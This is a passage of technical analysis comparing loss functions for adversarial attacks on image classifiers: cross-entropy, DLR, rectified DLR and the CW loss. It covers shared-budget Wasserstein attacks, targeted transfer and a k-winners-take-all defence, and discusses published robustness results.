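Cross-entropy is stronger than DLR in every row. Croce and Hein explain that maximising cross-entropy minimises the network's confidence in the true class, which helps when misclassification alone is not enough. The gradients fit this explanation, because cross-entropy keeps reducing that confidence after an error, whereas DLR can stall.

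The JEM results, however, are poor evidence that adversarial examples made with cross-entropy withstand randomness better. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging gradients, because randomness has little effect on that version, and then reused the same examples on JEM-1 and JEM-10. If the cross-entropy examples withstood randomness better, their lead should grow on those two versions. Instead, it shrinks from 5.4 points on JEM-0 to 4.7 on JEM-1 and 4.2 on JEM-10, and it also shrinks at the smaller budget. Cross-entropy leads on the later versions because it already succeeds on more images on JEM-0.

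That leaves three networks, on which cross-entropy leads by 0.6, 1.8 and 2.8 points. These leads are larger than the variation between runs, but cross-entropy also beats DLR on ten of the 17 ordinary networks without randomness. A better test would be to attack the same three networks with their randomness switched off and see whether the leads disappear. Croce and Hein did not test the CW loss on randomised networks.

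Averaging gradients over runs can also make cross-entropy less effective. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.999 in one run and 0.2 in another, where a wrong class has the remaining 0.8. The weights on the true class are −0.001 and −0.8, so the average gradient almost entirely follows the second run, where the network is already wrong. The CW loss would give both runs equal weight. Cross-entropy still does well if the same change to the image lowers the true class's score in most runs.

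DLR remains useful as a second attack. On the two Yang networks, where the only other attack in the combination is cross-entropy, adding DLR lowers robust accuracy by another 3 to 4 points.

The FAB attack returns points on or very near the decision boundary. It left 63.07% robust accuracy on JEM-10 at 8/255, compared with 11.69% for cross-entropy. Croce and Hein take this to confirm that FAB is unsuitable for randomised defences. But FAB did even worse on JEM-0, leaving 66.48%, so randomness cannot be its only problem on these models.

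### One budget for many images

An attacker may also have a single budget for a whole set of images. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, study attacks that limit the average change instead of the change to each image. If $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$ and there are $N$ images, the main version of the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\delta_i\|^2} \le \epsilon$$

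With four images and a budget of 8/255, the attacker could change one image by 16/255 and leave the other three unchanged. The attacker can therefore make small changes to images near the decision boundary and larger changes to those further away. The name comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another.

The attack has to decide how far to move each image as well as in which direction. Let $g_i$ be the fastest rate at which the loss of image $i$ rises per unit of distance. A small move of length $d_i$ then raises the total loss by about $\sum_i g_i d_i$. For a fixed sum of squared distances, this is largest when each $d_i$ is proportional to $g_i$, so the attack uses steps of length

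$$d_i = \eta \, \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j^2}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall step size. Ordinary PGD ignores the size of the gradient, but here it determines how the images share the budget. Cross-entropy is a poor guide for this, because its gradient tends to be small on confidently correct images and large on misclassified ones. DLR can also keep spending budget on images after they have become errors.

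Bai and colleagues therefore propose the rectified DLR loss, ReDLR:

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z, y) = \min\big(\mathrm{DLR}(z, y),\, 0\big)$$

The clipped DLR loss equals DLR on correctly classified images and 0 on all others, where its gradient is also zero. The CW attack of 2016 clips its margin term in the same way when $\kappa = 0$.

Suppose one image is already misclassified and has $g_1 = 3$, while another is still correctly classified and has $g_2 = 1$. Without rectification, the steps are $1.34\,\eta$ and $0.45\,\eta$, so most of the movement goes to the misclassified image. With rectification, $g_1$ becomes 0 and the second image moves by $1.41\,\eta$, about three times as far as before.

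The next table gives average accuracy over networks from RobustBench. The AutoAttack column uses a separate budget for each image, and the other three use the shared budget with 50 steps.

| Norm and budget | AutoAttack | Cross-entropy | DLR | ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

Every set of examples that respects the separate budgets also respects the shared one, so a perfect attack with the shared budget would leave accuracy no higher than AutoAttack does. DLR leaves it higher under both norms, while cross-entropy leaves it higher under $\ell_\infty$ and barely meets this bound under $\ell_2$. Only ReDLR benefits substantially from the shared budget.

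DLR and ReDLR differ only in rectification, which lowers accuracy by 33.5 points under $\ell_\infty$ and 17 under $\ell_2$. This comparison doesn't show that the ratio helps, because Bai and colleagues did not test rectified versions of cross-entropy or the CW loss, which would also stop using budget on misclassified images. They also don't explain why plain DLR is so much weaker than cross-entropy here.

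### Searching with a loss, then counting errors

ReDLR stops moving an image after an error, but the last step may have moved it further than necessary. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for errors from the division of the budget. The loss guides only the search, in which one or more attacks collect candidate errors for each image. The method then repeatedly halves the segment between the original image and each error to find a closer error. Finally, a linear program chooses among the candidates to cause as many errors as the shared budget allows.

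On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.71% under Bai and colleagues' attack alone and 31.42% when the attack's outputs were used as candidates. Some of this drop may come from a wider search, because the candidates also included outputs from runs with four times the budget. Le and colleagues reached 25.19% with their own search, which maximises the targeted margin $z_t - z_y$ for several wrong classes in turn.

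Their results also show that which of cross-entropy and DLR performs better can depend on the kind of budget. The table gives the accuracy of one ResNet-18 network per dataset, and APGD generates the candidates in every column.

| Dataset | Separate budgets, cross-entropy | Separate budgets, DLR | Shared budget, cross-entropy | Shared budget, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.39% | 57.58% | 36.42% | 40.59% |
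| CIFAR-100 | 33.55% | 28.85% | 13.12% | 14.52% |
| ImageNet | 29.34% | 27.34% | 9.12% | 11.81% |

On all three networks, DLR is stronger when each image has its own budget, and cross-entropy is stronger when the images share one. With a shared budget, cross-entropy is also stronger on each dataset in averages over 18 networks. When budgets are separate, the attack only has to find an error within the limit. When the budget is shared, a nearer error leaves more of it for other images. Cross-entropy may do better in this case because it leads to points from which the halving procedure finds nearer errors, but Le and colleagues did not test this explanation.

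### When the average loss ranks networks wrongly

Cross-entropy, the CW loss and DLR can all rank networks in the wrong order when an evaluator averages them over many images. Le and colleagues prove that, for each of these losses and any positive budget, there are a set of images and two classifiers for which the first classifier has a robust accuracy arbitrarily close to 0% and the second has 100%, yet the highest average loss an attack can reach is lower for the first.

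The proof relies on the fact that correct decisions can have a loss well below that of any error, but can also have one that equals, exceeds or comes arbitrarily close to the lowest loss of an error. A network that makes many errors by small margins can therefore have a low average loss if a few very confident correct decisions pull the average down.

This can happen with DLR even though the loss has a fixed lower limit on correct decisions. Suppose two classifiers are tested on ten images, and their logits don't change within the budget, so no attack affects them. Classifier A misclassifies nine images with a DLR loss of 0.01 each and classifies the tenth correctly with a loss of −1, so its average is −0.091. Classifier B classifies all ten correctly with a loss of −0.01 each, so its average is −0.01. B's higher average makes it look easier to fool than A, even though B classifies every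 image correctly.

The result holds for both separate and shared budgets. It concerns comparisons between networks, so it doesn't show which loss gives the strongest attack on a single network.

Le and colleagues also looked for such disagreements between existing networks. They compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others, and one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the first. They then picked images on which a network that misclassified the image had a lower cross-entropy than another that classified it correctly. Because they selected these images deliberately, the examples show that the problem exists in trained networks but not how common it is.

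### Examples meant to fool another network

Sometimes the attacker can compute gradients on one network but wants to fool another. A large margin on the first network makes the attack more likely to work on the second, so Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ when they tested transfer to a distilled network.

For untargeted attacks, cross-entropy's continued push after an error is an advantage. A targeted attack turns this advantage around. It maximises $\log p_t$, the logarithm of the target's probability, with the weights

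$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

These weights vanish as the target's probability approaches 1. If the target has a logit of 5 and the other classes have 3, 1 and 0, the weight on the target is 0.138. Raising the target's logit to 20 reduces the weight to about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The direction of a sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size until rounding becomes a problem. But if an attack adds up gradients over many steps without rescaling them, the late gradients contribute almost nothing, so the attack has difficulty increasing the margin further.

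Maximising the target's logit alone avoids this, because that logit's weight is always 1. But it does nothing to hold down the other classes, and one of them may rise along with the target. The targeted margin $z_t - z_y$ also keeps a constant gradient, but it holds down only the true class, so a third class could still win on the second network.

Targeted DLR is the least suitable of these objectives for building up a large margin. Once the target ranks first, the loss is

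$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_t - \left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

If the true class is in fourth place or lower, raising the target's logit usually lowers this ratio. If the target's logit is 5 and the others are 3, 1 and 0, with the true class at 0, the loss is about 1.11. Raising the target's logit to 10 lowers the loss to about 1.05, even though the model now misclassifies the example more confidently. The ratio makes the loss independent of scale, but it also stops rewarding a larger lead for the target.

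These formulas predict that logit objectives have an advantage over cross-entropy in targeted transfer. They cannot predict the size of the advantage, because it depends on how similar the two networks are. Cross-entropy beat the CW loss in the transfer test by Mądry and colleagues, but that test was untargeted, so it doesn't settle the question for targeted transfer.

### A network with uninformative gradients

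Changing the loss helps only if the derivatives of the logits carry useful information. They do not in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which uses a *k-winners-take-all* rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k = 1$ and the two largest activations are 0.50 and 0.49. A tiny change to the image can put the second ahead of the first. The first is then set to zero, the second is kept, and the logits jump.

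The gradient does not reflect such a jump because it is computed with the network's current winners held fixed. The loss only sets the weights on the logit gradients, so changing the loss cannot recover information about nearby points that those gradients lack.

Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with five restarts lowered it to 32.38% with cross-entropy, 32.09% with the CW loss and 31.27% with DLR. Neither the loss nor the search method made much difference, as six versions of PGD with each loss left accuracy between 33% and 38%.

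Restarts had an unusually large effect. With cross-entropy, five restarts lowered robust accuracy to 32.38%, from 39.99% with a single run, whereas on the Carmon network they lowered it by only 0.27 points. This suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on where the search starts. FAB, which also relies on gradients, did not break any images.

Square Attack needs only the network's scores, so it can exploit a jump. With its usual settings, it reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%. Croce and Hein then ran it on 500 images with twice as many queries and ten restarts, and robust accuracy was 8.0%.
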